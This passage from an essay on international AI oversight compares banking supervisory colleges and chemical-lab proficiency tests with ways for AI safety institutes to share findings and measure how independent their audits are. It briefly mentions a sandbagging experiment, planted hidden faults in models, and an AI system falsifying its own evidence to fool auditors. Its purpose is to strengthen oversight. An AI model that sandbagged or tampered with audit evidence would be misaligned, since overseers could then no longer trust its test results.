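The shortcomings matter more for catching scattered signs. In some colleges the home supervisor provided most of the information and raised most of the challenges, while host supervisors said less than they could have. Papers sometimes arrived shortly before a meeting. Discussions mostly covered the bank one subsidiary at a time, which left less room for risks that affected the whole group. Some colleges settled parts of their joint decisions in writing, with little discussion of the figures. The EBA chose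 these six colleges partly because it expected room for improvement, so the average college may do better.

The EBA's staff found a more serious version of the same problem in colleges of another kind, which bring together the authorities that watch one financial firm for money laundering. Its *Report on the Functioning of AML/CFT Colleges in 2024-25* (2025) covers 258 of these colleges, most with three to five members. Only 19% had agreed on a common approach or joint action. That figure alone is weak evidence, since some firms have no problem that crosses borders. But EBA staff also attended meetings of nine colleges, and most of those colleges made no serious attempt to find out whether their members had concerns in common.

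Members described their own findings in turn, and few asked whether a colleague's problem was related to theirs. The supervisors in charge rarely summarised what they had heard or looked for a pattern. In one college, several authorities had found similar faults, yet nobody discussed fixing them together. In the opening example, the authorities in London, Seoul and Brussels would each report their sign at the same meeting without discussing whether the signs were related.

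Much of the remedy is clerical. Some lead supervisors had every member fill in a spreadsheet before the meeting, and one of them then summarised the answers for everyone. The EBA also kept a central database of weaknesses reported by national authorities. Each month its staff looked for entries about firms that had a college and passed them to the lead supervisor. A new EU authority took over the EBA's role in these colleges in January 2026. AI bodies could copy this practice at little cost by giving someone the job of matching one report with another.

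### The college that watched BCCI

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a supervisory college from the late 1980s, but BCCI stayed open until July 1991 despite an enormous fraud. It was officially based in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands but ran its business from London, and for years it used two auditors, so no supervisor could see all of it. Luxembourg's authority calculated that 98% of the group's activities lay outside its jurisdiction. In 1985 it suggested an arrangement that would have put the Bank of England in charge, but the Bank of England discouraged it. "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate," a Bank of England director later told Parliament, according to *The Regulators*, a chapter of a 1992 US Senate report on the scandal.

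Luxembourg then pressed for a supervisory college as the next best option. Its first members, from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland, met in 1988, and others joined later. The US Federal Reserve was not among the first members, although BCCI secretly controlled First American, a large bank in Washington, through front men. The Federal Reserve had approved the takeover in 1981 after assurances that BCCI was not behind it. Several authorities had evidence that the assurances were false.

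| Evidence | Who had it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| BCCI might be using front men to buy American banks | The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, by 1981 | It failed to tell the Federal Reserve, apparently by oversight |
| BCCI owned First American | The US Treasury, told by the CIA in 1985 and 1986 | The Treasury did not pass it on |
| Information on the same ownership | US tax investigators, early 1989 | They told the Federal Reserve, which did not follow it up adequately |
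| BCCI had lent huge sums against First American's shares | The college, in 1988; the Bank of England in more detail, by spring 1990 | The Bank withheld it when the Federal Reserve asked |

The college saw an important piece of the evidence, BCCI's large loans, at its first meeting. Lord Justice Bingham, who led the official British inquiry, found that the supervisors mentioned the loans but did not examine them in detail or ask for a timetable to reduce them. They also discussed inviting more authorities, perhaps including the Americans, but a senior BCCI manager objected that so large a college would be unmanageable. The objection was reasonable and close to the Basel Committee's later warning, but it also served the bank's interests.

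In spring 1989 BCCI's auditors told the college that some of the bank's largest borrowers weren't paying interest. According to *The Regulators*, neither Luxembourg nor the Bank of England proposed any specific action. A year later the auditors reported "false and deceitful" transactions to the Bank of England. The Bank of England feared that publicity would cause a run, so it agreed with BCCI, the auditors and the government of Abu Dhabi to keep the problems quiet during a rescue attempt. The Senate report estimates that withholding the loan evidence delayed the Federal Reserve's full investigation by about eight months.

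Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, spoke up about BCCI from outside the supervisory arrangement. He was pursuing a criminal case against the bank and had no duty to keep it open. He obtained audit reports and alerted the Federal Reserve. He had fewer reasons to hold back than the bank's supervisors, who at first had more information than he did.

The college may still have helped. A Treasury minister told the House of Commons that the scale of the fraud began to emerge only after one auditor took over worldwide and supervisors started to meet (Hansard, 1992). Since both changes came at about the same time, it is hard to tell how much the college helped. Bingham thought the main lesson was that countries should outlaw banking groups whose structure makes them hard to supervise. The United States had already passed a law in 1991 that bars foreign banks from entering unless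 a home authority supervises the whole group.

Bingham's advice would apply fairly directly to AI. A government could bar a model unless its developer lets at least one overseer see how it trains, tests and uses its models across all its offices. But this would work only in markets the developer can't easily do without.

### Fortis: shared facts, different conclusions

Sharing information doesn't ensure that supervisors agree on what it means. Fortis, a Belgian-Dutch bank, overstretched itself in 2007 by helping to buy the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Belgium's authority led the group's supervision, and the Belgian and Dutch supervisors had long worked together and exchanged information. When Fortis ran short of cash in September 2008, they still disagreed about its condition and how urgent the situation was.

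The governments of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg announced a joint €11.2 billion rescue of Fortis on 28 September. It ended on 3 October, when the Dutch state bought the bank's Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion, and the group broke up largely along national lines. Fortis was not hiding a fraud from supervisors who barely knew it, as BCCI had. Its supervisors came from neighbouring countries and had an established relationship, but each government still put its own depositors and taxpayers first.

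The disagreement could have helped to detect dangers, because two supervisors who had reached different conclusions from the same figures had a reason to look for a mistake. But a college that first discovers such a difference during a crisis has little time to resolve it. AI bodies could discover their differences much earlier by discussing a hypothetical case, such as whether a particular set of test results would lead each of them to delay a release.

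### Why supervisors keep bad news to themselves

The Bank of England's silence reflected more than its own failings. Holthausen and Rønde's *Cooperation in international banking supervision* (2004) models national supervisors who each want what is best for their own country. They communicate by what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the receiver can't check.

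Suppose a supervisor privately grades a bank from 1 (sound) to 10 (hopeless). Its country would lose many jobs if the bank closed, so the supervisor favours closure only at 7 or above. A neighbouring country has many of the bank's depositors but few of its jobs, and favours closure at 5 or above. If the true grade is 5 or 6, the first supervisor has a reason to report 4. The neighbour can guess this, so even when a reported 4 is honest, the neighbour can't tell whether the true grade is 4, 5 or 6.

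In Holthausen and Rønde's model, supervisors can't make the best possible decisions about closing banks unless their countries' interests coincide completely, though their decisions improve as those interests come closer. A later version of *Cooperation in International Banking Supervision* finds that supervisors close some banks they should keep open and keep open some they should close. A bank can also arrange its investments across countries to escape closure.

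The country where an AI developer is based has similar reasons to keep findings quiet. Bad news about a model could reduce the country's revenue, investment and perhaps its lead over rivals, while much of the harm might fall abroad. Foreign spies could also use a warning to work out where to look. Governments' interests are most alike on dangers that would hurt them all, such as an engineered pandemic, and differ more when one country's model could give it an advantage over the others.

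The cheap-talk model, which assumes that claims can't be verified, doesn't fit findings that another oversight body can reproduce, such as a way past an AI system's safeguards. But a college most needs to combine vague suspicions, which are much harder to check. A body can also withhold findings that others could have checked.

In practice cooperation seems to help, even with imperfect incentives. *The Economics of Supranational Bank Supervision* (Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, 2023) collects the supervisory agreements signed by 93 countries and compares the stability of international banks whose operations are covered to different degrees. Cooperation generally made banks more stable. The effect was larger for smaller international banks, and when supervisors were stricter and had better information.

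That last result suggests that a college of AI supervisors can't make up for weak testers or poor access, because pooling adds most when members already have findings worth pooling. Bank stability is also an indirect measure of detection. Banks might become safer because supervisors spot more problems, because they act together on problems they already knew about, or because banks behave better when they expect their supervisors to talk.

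### What AI bodies tell each other

No body in the Network acts as a home supervisor does in a bank's college. The Network deals with testing in general, whereas a college would bring together the bodies that oversee one developer and make someone responsible for assembling what they know about it. Under the Network's founding text, members share evaluation results "as appropriate", so a member can share everything or nothing.

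Two members, the British and American institutes, went further in late 2024 by jointly testing an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released and publishing their findings. Such cooperation depends on the goodwill of governments as well as developers, as the dispute over British access showed.

*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) addresses what these two institutes should tell the other members. It proposes sorting information by how useful it would be to others, how much it could upset developers and how much harm a leak could do.

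| Thurnherr's advice | Kinds of information |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing and risk-management standards; test software; definitions of an AI incident; lessons on running an institute |
| Decide case by case | Early research; risk forecasts; detailed test methods; test results once a model is out |
| Don't share with the whole Network for now | Test results before release; access to unreleased models; cyber incidents at developers; companies' secrets |

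The reasoning is sensible because a developer that cooperates voluntarily may stop if its secrets reach ten governments. Thurnherr also allows for sharing sensitive material with individual trusted allies.

Yet members who followed this advice would share most freely what makes them alike, such as standards and software, and hold back much of what would let them combine separate findings. They would usually catch more dangers by keeping their methods different and sharing their suspicions. The risk of a leak is a good reason to withhold the details of a finding, but a weaker reason to withhold that the finding exists. In the opening example, each body needed to share only a yes or a no.

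Even a yes-or-no answer could reveal sensitive information. If a college learned that one body had concerns about an unreleased model's biological capabilities, a leak could damage the developer and attract people who want to steal the model. A small secretariat could limit this risk by collecting members' concerns and contacting them only when two reports involved the same model. Members would have to trust the secretariat, but that is easier than trusting nine other governments.

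The EU has some of these arrangements among its member states. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, national authorities can jointly investigate certain high-risk systems that pose a serious risk in several member states, with the AI Office coordinating. If a national authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the general-purpose model inside it, it can ask the AI Office for help. A country that restricts a dangerous system must inform the others, and the Commission settles any dispute.

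The Act also sets up a panel of independent scientists who can send the AI Office a formal alert if they have reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU. Because they don't need proof, the panel could act on weak signs of danger, provided that national authorities share them. None of these arrangements includes Britain, Japan or the United States, where many of the relevant tests and models are.

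Sharing remains undeveloped in most places. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment couldn't count confidential channels, so it may understate what governments tell each other. Qiao and colleagues want countries to coordinate their evaluations, incident reports and responses so that one country's finding can protect the rest. Their report is one of the few in this debate with both Chinese and Western contributors, which matters because the Network doesn't include China.

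If a college for a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic followed the banking model, the American centre would be the home supervisor and would choose the members. But the centre can't compel developers to do anything, while the EU AI Office, which can, would only be a host. Banking colleges mostly avoid this problem. A rotating chair, or a secretariat that answers to all the members, would suit AI better than an exact copy of the banking model.

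### Pooling too early

Exchanging views can also destroy the independence that makes pooling them useful. Suppose a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, and each of ten bodies forms the right first impression 70% of the time, independently of the others. They announce their conclusions one after another. If the first two agree, the third should go along with them even if its own evidence points the other way, because two impressions outweigh one. The fourth and all later bodies are in the same position.

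The first two bodies are both wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and all ten then announce the wrong conclusion. If each had reported its own impression, all ten would have been wrong about six times in a million. When we include the cases in which the first two disagree and a later pair sets the direction, a majority ends up wrong 15% of the time. With separate impressions, a majority is wrong only 5% of the time. Another 10% of cases end in a tie, from which ministers can at least see that the evidence is divided.

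Each body makes the best use of what it has heard, and the group still throws away eight of its ten pieces of evidence.

Early pooling can narrow the range of research as well as the range of verdicts. Thurnherr warns of a "monoculture" if institutes share so much that they stop duplicating each other's work, since new methods need several teams to scrutinise them. An institute that has shared its strategy widely may also find it harder to change that strategy later. Thurnherr raises these as possible problems and leaves it to other researchers to establish how large they are.

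Bodies can get most of the benefit of pooling without this drawback if they write down their own conclusions before exchanging them. Some money-laundering supervisors do this, perhaps unintentionally, when they fill in spreadsheets before a meeting. The EBA wants papers to arrive earlier, which could work against this if the home supervisor's assessment arrives first. Host supervisors would be better prepared, but also more likely to start from the home supervisor's view.

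Sharing the underlying evidence is also more useful than sharing only the verdict. In the example, the third body hears only "dangerous" or "harmless". If the first two also said how sure they were and which tests they had run, the third could notice that both had relied on the same doubtful test.

Waiting to share findings is also risky when a danger is urgent. If UK AISI found that a model already on sale could disable a power grid, it would be absurd to keep quiet until Japan had finished its tests. Bodies could share serious alarms immediately, though this might lead others to exaggerate what they find. They could hold back reassuring results until everybody had reported, because an early all-clear could lead others to stop looking.

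### One inspectorate for everybody

If separate bodies struggle to combine what they know, governments could give that job to a single body. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the network of national institutes, harmonise national rules and monitor whether countries applied them. Later it might try audits and inspections of data centres. Countries without an oversight system certified by the agency could not import the most advanced chips.

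This proposal depends on developers continuing to need enormous numbers of scarce chips, which inspectors can find and governments can withhold. Belfield accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if training became cheaper or easier to spread across many sites. Withholding chips would also give less leverage over the United States, which already controls much of the supply.

Banking offers some support for a single supervisor. Holthausen and Rønde found that letting a supranational supervisor decide whether to close a bank could improve the decision, even if that supervisor had no information of its own. The supranational supervisor would weigh every country's interests, so national supervisors would have less to gain by misleading it. Since 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the euro area's largest banks, using teams that include national staff. *The architecture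 of supervision* (2019), a working paper published by the ECB, predicts that a large central supervisor would work more efficiently and see the whole banking sector, but might lack local supervisors' specialist knowledge and closeness to the banks.

A single AI inspectorate would remove the gaps between national bodies. Nobody could assume that another country was checking, and a developer could not give regulators in London and Brussels different accounts. But one organisation can still fail to combine what it knows. Other federal agencies already had, in their Washington files, most of the information about BCCI that the Federal Reserve lacked.

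An inspectorate would also have one set of blind spots. If it missed 20% of dangers, half the rate of a national body in the earlier examples, it would do as well as the ten bodies whose misses shared a cause, probably at much lower cost. Three national bodies whose misses were independent would do far better, together missing only 6.4%. The case for an inspectorate is therefore strongest if the national bodies already depend on the same tools, access and advice, because there is less variety to lose.

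Governments could create an inspectorate without abolishing their own bodies. If a single national body that missed 40% of dangers kept working independently of the inspectorate, the two together would miss 8%. Belfield's agency would have the advantage of leaving national systems in place. But it would also harmonise them, and unless it stopped at minimum standards, this could make the national bodies miss the same dangers as the agency.

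A supranational inspectorate may be better suited to dangers that spread across borders. Beck and Wagner (2016) argue that supranational bank supervision is more likely to be worthwhile when a bank failure in one country does great harm abroad and when failures would harm the countries to a similar degree. A model that could help someone start a pandemic meets the first condition and nearly meets the second. A model that manipulates voters in one language, or gives illegal advice under one country's law, meets neither very well, and a local body would be more likely to notice it than a distant inspectorate.

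## What makes oversight independent, and how to test for it

Governments need to know how independent their checks are, whether they keep ten bodies or pair an inspectorate with one national body. Ghanem treats independence as something that has to be measured for each pair of checkers, so a body can be independent of one peer but not of another.

### Three grades, of which the lowest counts

Ghanem and Al-Bander replace the label "independent" with grades from 0 to 3 on three questions. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, but the questions also apply to national oversight bodies.

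| Question | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The people who run the system | Another team in the same organisation | A firm that the audited company hires and pays | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access |
| What technical parts do the auditor and the system share? | Model, tools and hosting | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | At most a cloud service | No AI components, and separate routes to the data |
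| Who could falsify the evidence unnoticed? | The AI system itself | The company that runs it or supplies the model | The supplier, but only before logging the record | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets 0 if it uses the audited system's own model to check that system's unprotected reports. If a company won't disclose which components it uses, the auditor gets at most 1 for shared parts.

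The test uses the lowest grade because a cheat needs only one weakness. A captured auditor will approve anything, an auditor with the system's blind spots will miss what the system misses, and falsified records can support any claim. If an auditor scores 3, 3 and 0, the average is a respectable 2, but the cheat will exploit whatever scored 0.

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested this rule in a model, using detection rates they chose rather than measured. They compared each of the 64 possible combinations of grades with the share of faults an audit with those grades would catch in its weakest category. Averaging the grades gave an audit too much credit in 92% of combinations, and taking the lowest did so in 27%. But multiplying the three grades predicted detection slightly better than taking the lowest. Audits with an overall grade of 1 caught anywhere from none to 52% of the faults in their weakest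 category, so readers need to see all three grades.

The 52% came from an in-house team that used different technology and tamper-proof records. An outside firm that used the same model family as the system it audited caught only 9%. Both figures depend heavily on the chosen values, so they can't show how large the difference would be in practice. They suggest that a government should check which tools its bodies share before it changes who reports to whom.

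The weakest-link argument also fits deliberate cheating better than honest mistakes. If a developer has overlooked a fault, auditors with good tools may find it even when the records are poorly protected. Authentic evidence can also be incomplete. A tamper-proof log may cover only the first half of a test, so Ghanem and Al-Bander also ask auditors to state what each important record covers.

### Two imagined bodies

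Imagine two new national bodies, North and South. North tests models with the developer's consent, through the developer's own connection, and relies on logs the developer supplies. It uses Inspect and the same AI grader as most other bodies. South has a legal right to obtain models and runs them on its own computers. It writes its own test software and uses a grader from a company whose models it isn't testing. It also requires developers to file their records with an outside witness, who would notice later changes.

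| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 2 | 3 |
| Parts shared with the developer | 1 | 2 |
| Evidence | 1 | 2 |
| **Overall grade** | **1** | **2** |
| Parts shared with other bodies | 0 | 2 |

North gets 2 for control because its government funds it but can't enforce access. The last row is an addition to the scheme, which compares an auditor only with the system it audits. Without that row, ten bodies could all score as well as South while using one another's tools and missing the same dangers.

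A grade for independence doesn't measure skill. Suppose an existing body misses 40% of dangers, North misses 30% and South misses 50%. If the existing body also misses most of what North misses, the two together might miss 25% of all dangers. If South's misses are independent of the existing body's, those two would miss only 20%. South would then be the better addition, even though it misses more than North on its own. These figures are invented, and a government would need a test to find the real ones.

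### Planting faults

The most direct test is to plant faults and see which bodies miss them. Suppose researchers train 100 models, each with one hidden fault, and mix them with harmless models. Two bodies examine all the models without knowing which are faulty. Each body misses 40 faults, including 25 that both miss. If their misses were independent, they would share about 16 (40% of 40). The ratio of actual to expected shared misses is therefore 25/16, or about 1.6. A ratio of 1 would mean independence, and a ratio below 1 would mean that each body tends to catch what the other misses.

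The test includes harmless models because otherwise a body could get a perfect score by flagging every model. In the sandbagging experiment by Taylor and colleagues, the testers at first flagged every harmless model. The experiment had only one team, so it couldn't measure overlap between teams.

Ghanem recommends calculating a separate ratio for each kind of fault, because two checkers can be independent on one kind and make the same mistakes on another. Each ratio needs to be based on many faults. If the two bodies examined only 20 faults and each missed eight, including five that both missed, the ratio would again be about 1.6, but that could easily be chance.

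It also takes more than two bodies to find out why misses overlap. In the earlier examples, pairs of bodies missed 25% of dangers whether a shared cause hid some dangers completely or some were just hard to find. With 100 planted faults, the two explanations predict different results for larger groups:

| Bodies tested | All miss, if a shared cause hides some faults | All miss, if some faults are hard |
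|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 21 | 17 |
| 5 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 |

Ghanem and Al-Bander make the same point about panels of auditors, that at least three are needed to tell the explanations apart. In this example, the difference between 21 and 17 is too small to be conclusive, so a test with five bodies would be much better.

In a small experiment by Zietsman (2026), using several AI reviewers helped catch one fault but not another. Four reviewers, from three model families, each examined five faulty programs five times. One program had swapped the required fuel reserves for jets and piston aircraft. Three reviewers missed this every time, but Google's Gemini always caught it. Another program broke a rule about which medical codes can serve as a patient's main diagnosis, and all four reviewers missed it in all 20 attempts. Automated checks based on the written rules caught all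 five faults. Whoever wrote the checks knew where the faults were, so this result exaggerates how well such checks would work in practice. But it shows how a different method can expose a fault that more reviewers would not.

The models in *AuditBench* (2026) could supply much of the material for such a test. Ghanem reports that in a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, the finalists' automated systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and also 18 real ones that nobody had known about. This is some evidence that checkers who find planted faults can find real ones too, though nobody knows how many real flaws the systems missed.

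Bodies could also learn to pass the test without getting better at their work. Ghanem therefore advises keeping the planted cases secret, replacing them regularly, and measuring again whenever a checker changes its model. Making new cases each time is probably the most demanding part of this method.

### How chemical laboratories do it

For decades, national laboratories that look for chemical weapons have taken proficiency tests in which they identify chemicals that the organisers have added to samples. They must keep passing these tests to remain designated by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which sends designated laboratories samples from inspections and suspected attacks. A laboratory needs three A grades, or two As and a B, in its last three tests (OPCW, 2024), and a false alarm results in an F. A laboratory that does badly can be suspended, according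 to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*.

The published results show what each laboratory missed, a kind of record that AI oversight lacks. In the test that ended in March 2025, a British laboratory prepared samples containing eight chemicals and a Brazilian one marked the answers. OPCW (2025) gives the results for 23 other laboratories that reported on time. Seven identified all eight chemicals. The other 16 all failed to report chemical G, and ten of those also failed to report chemical B. These two chemicals account for 26 of the 32 omissions.

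The average laboratory failed to report 17% of the chemicals. If the omissions had been independent, two laboratories picked at random would both have omitted the same chemical about 3% of the time. The actual rate was about 8%. The laboratories' mistakes overlapped even though they served many different governments.

Even so, having many laboratories would have helped, because chemical G was hard but not impossible to find. Three laboratories picked at random would all have omitted it 32% of the time, but ten would have done so less than 1% of the time. This was only one test with eight chemicals, and AI testers have a much less settled idea of what to look for, so the figures may not apply to AI oversight. Still, the test is better evidence about national bodies than any experiment with AI graders.

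AI bodies could also copy the follow-up. Any laboratory that makes an error must explain the cause and what it has done about it before it can take the next test. But if all 16 laboratories adopted one successful laboratory's method, they might find chemical G next time and also share any gaps in that method.

They could also make the test resemble real work. *Sample Proficiency Test exercise*, by the American laboratory LLNL, explains that designated laboratories would receive a real sample with two harmless ones for comparison, all unlabelled. Laboratories taking the official tests at the time were told which sample was the blank, so LLNL tried a more realistic version. For AI bodies, the equivalent would be harmless models that look just like the faulty ones.

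### Estimating the faults that nobody found

Planted faults can only be of kinds that somebody thought to plant. Another test uses the real faults that oversight bodies find. It relies on capture–recapture, a method from ecology in which researchers estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Software engineers have used the method since 1992 to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*.

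Suppose Body A finds 20 faults in a model, Body B finds 15, and 12 of these are the same. A has found 12 of B's 15 faults, or 80%. If A has also found 80% of all the faults, the total is

20 × 15 / 12 = 25

Together, the bodies have found 23 different faults (20 + 15 − 12), which would leave only two.

This works only if the bodies find faults independently. If they tend to find the same easy faults, A will find a larger share of the faults on B's list than of all the faults, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose the model has 40 faults, but 15 of them appear only in a version that neither body has seen. The bodies would still find 20 and 15, with 12 in common, and estimate a total of 25. They would think two faults remained when there were 17.

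The planted-fault example shows the same error. A and B each find 60 of the 100 faults, including 45 that both find, so the formula gives a total of 60 × 60 / 45 = 80. Together the bodies have found 75 faults, so they would conclude that five were left, when there are 25.

Governments could use planted faults to correct the estimate for real ones. If the formula estimates 80 planted faults when there are 100, they could raise the estimate of 25 real faults in the same proportion, to about 31. That would leave eight faults to find instead of two. The correction is rough because findings may overlap more for real faults than for planted ones, but it is better than assuming independence.

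Software engineers have seen this bias in practice. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam report that the method underestimates the number of remaining faults because inspections don't fully meet its assumptions. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found no version of the method accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. Two or three national bodies should therefore treat their estimate as a minimum.

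The method can work well if one source of evidence differs enough from the others. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, replayed AI agents' actions while interrupting the software that logged them, then estimated how many actions had occurred. With two kinds of activity log and a record of the system's final state, the estimated range included the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. With the activity logs alone, the range included it in only 10. Theodoro had interrupted both kinds of log at the same moment, so they lost many of the same actions, but the final state did not depend on either log.

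No one could tell from the estimates alone when they were wrong. National bodies would have to look for shared causes of error in how they work and, where possible, add a different source of findings, such as incident reports from users.

They would also need to agree on which findings refer to the same fault. If A and B described two of their 12 shared faults so differently that nobody matched them, the estimate would rise from 25 to 30. Treating different faults as the same would lower the estimate. Clear descriptions in a common format would help, and they cost far less than a set of planted faults.

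### Examining a model separately

Two bodies can also examine the same model for the same danger, each filing a dated report before seeing the other's. This blind parallel examination requires no planted faults, and neither body can adjust its conclusion to fit the other's. Ghanem similarly recommends that people reviewing an AI system's work record their own judgement before seeing the system's, because people who see its answer first may adopt its assumptions.

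When two bodies' reports disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement is harder to interpret. Suppose each body misses 40% of dangers. If their misses are independent, 57% of the dangers they find between them will appear in only one report. With the overlap from the planted-fault example, this falls to 40%. But two independent bodies that each missed only 25% of dangers would also produce a figure of 40%. High agreement can therefore mean either that the bodies miss few dangers or that they miss the same ones, and planted faults are needed to tell which.

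No national AI body appears to have used any of these three tests to measure how much the dangers it misses overlap with those another body misses. The 2024 pilot came closest, and the later joint exercises involved less separate examination.

Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the model and lead at least one part. That would let more bodies work separately. The Network could then add a blind stage by asking members to submit their conclusions before discussing them. The main drawbacks would be duplicated work and a short delay. Doing this for even one model a year would be a useful start.

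### What to change first

Some ways to make bodies more independent need little more than an agreement, while others need new laws. The likely gains below are judgements, because nobody has measured them for AI oversight.

| Change | Main cost | Likely gain |
|---|---|---|
| Record conclusions before sharing them | A short delay | High for the price |
| Agree to use different methods | New tests; results that are harder to compare | High if bodies now share tools |
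| Specialise by threat or language | Fewer bodies check each danger | High for dangers that nobody tests for |
| Give more bodies legal access | New laws; conflict with other governments | High when developers refuse access |
| Use separate funding and staff | Duplicated work; competition for scarce experts | Good protection from pressure; less effect on blind spots |

Recording conclusions first is the obvious place to start, because members don't have to change how they test.

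Using different methods probably improves detection most, but replacing one company's AI grader with another's may not be different enough. Ghanem notes that companies train their models on much of the same public text. Programs that follow fixed rules don't share habits learned from that text, but they find only the faults they were written to find. In one engineering standard, the expected share of failures from common causes is about 0.5–5% for diverse safety electronics. Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate a share of up to 46% for Kohli's panel of AI graders. The comparison is rough because their estimate assumes a 10% miss rate, but it suggests that using graders from several AI companies is a weak form of diversity.

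Specialisation takes little extra effort because bodies already differ in what they know, but at least two bodies should still specialise in each of the most serious threats. Dividing the work by language also depends on who belongs to the group. For example, the Network tested AI agents in Hindi and Telugu without a member from India.

Giving each oversight body its own legal right of access is the hardest change to make. If the bodies all see the same finished model already, another right of access will add little unless a body uses it to see something different, such as how the company uses the model internally.

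Oversight bodies with separate funding can still buy the same software and hire people with the same training. Governments could recruit from other fields, such as banking security or hospital safety, as well as from AI companies. This might bring in different ideas about what can go wrong, although nobody seems to have tested this.

### Improving one body or adding another

Suppose a government has one oversight body that misses 40% of dangers, and enough money either to halve that rate to 20% or to set up a second body as good as the first is now. If the two bodies' misses overlapped as much as in the planted-fault example, they would miss 25% together, and improving the existing body would be better. If their misses were independent, they would miss only 16% together, and the government should add the second body.

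A planted-fault test gives the break-even point between adding a second body and improving the first. Body B caught 15 of the 40 faults that Body A missed, so adding B is as good as removing 37.5% of A's misses. If the government can remove more than that by giving A more staff, time or computing power, it should improve A instead. Doing so may also avoid the extra false alarms that a second body would raise.

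Neither choice helps much with dangers that a shared cause hides. In the earlier example, an unfinished version of the model hid 20% of dangers from all the bodies, and two bodies together missed 25%. If the developer provided the finished version in half of those cases, the two would miss about 16%. Persuading the developer to do this could cost much less than setting up a new institute.

A new body also has to be reasonably competent. If the existing body misses 40% of dangers, adding a completely independent one that catches only a tenth of dangers would still leave 36% missed. The government might still want the new body in case the existing one is closed or captured.
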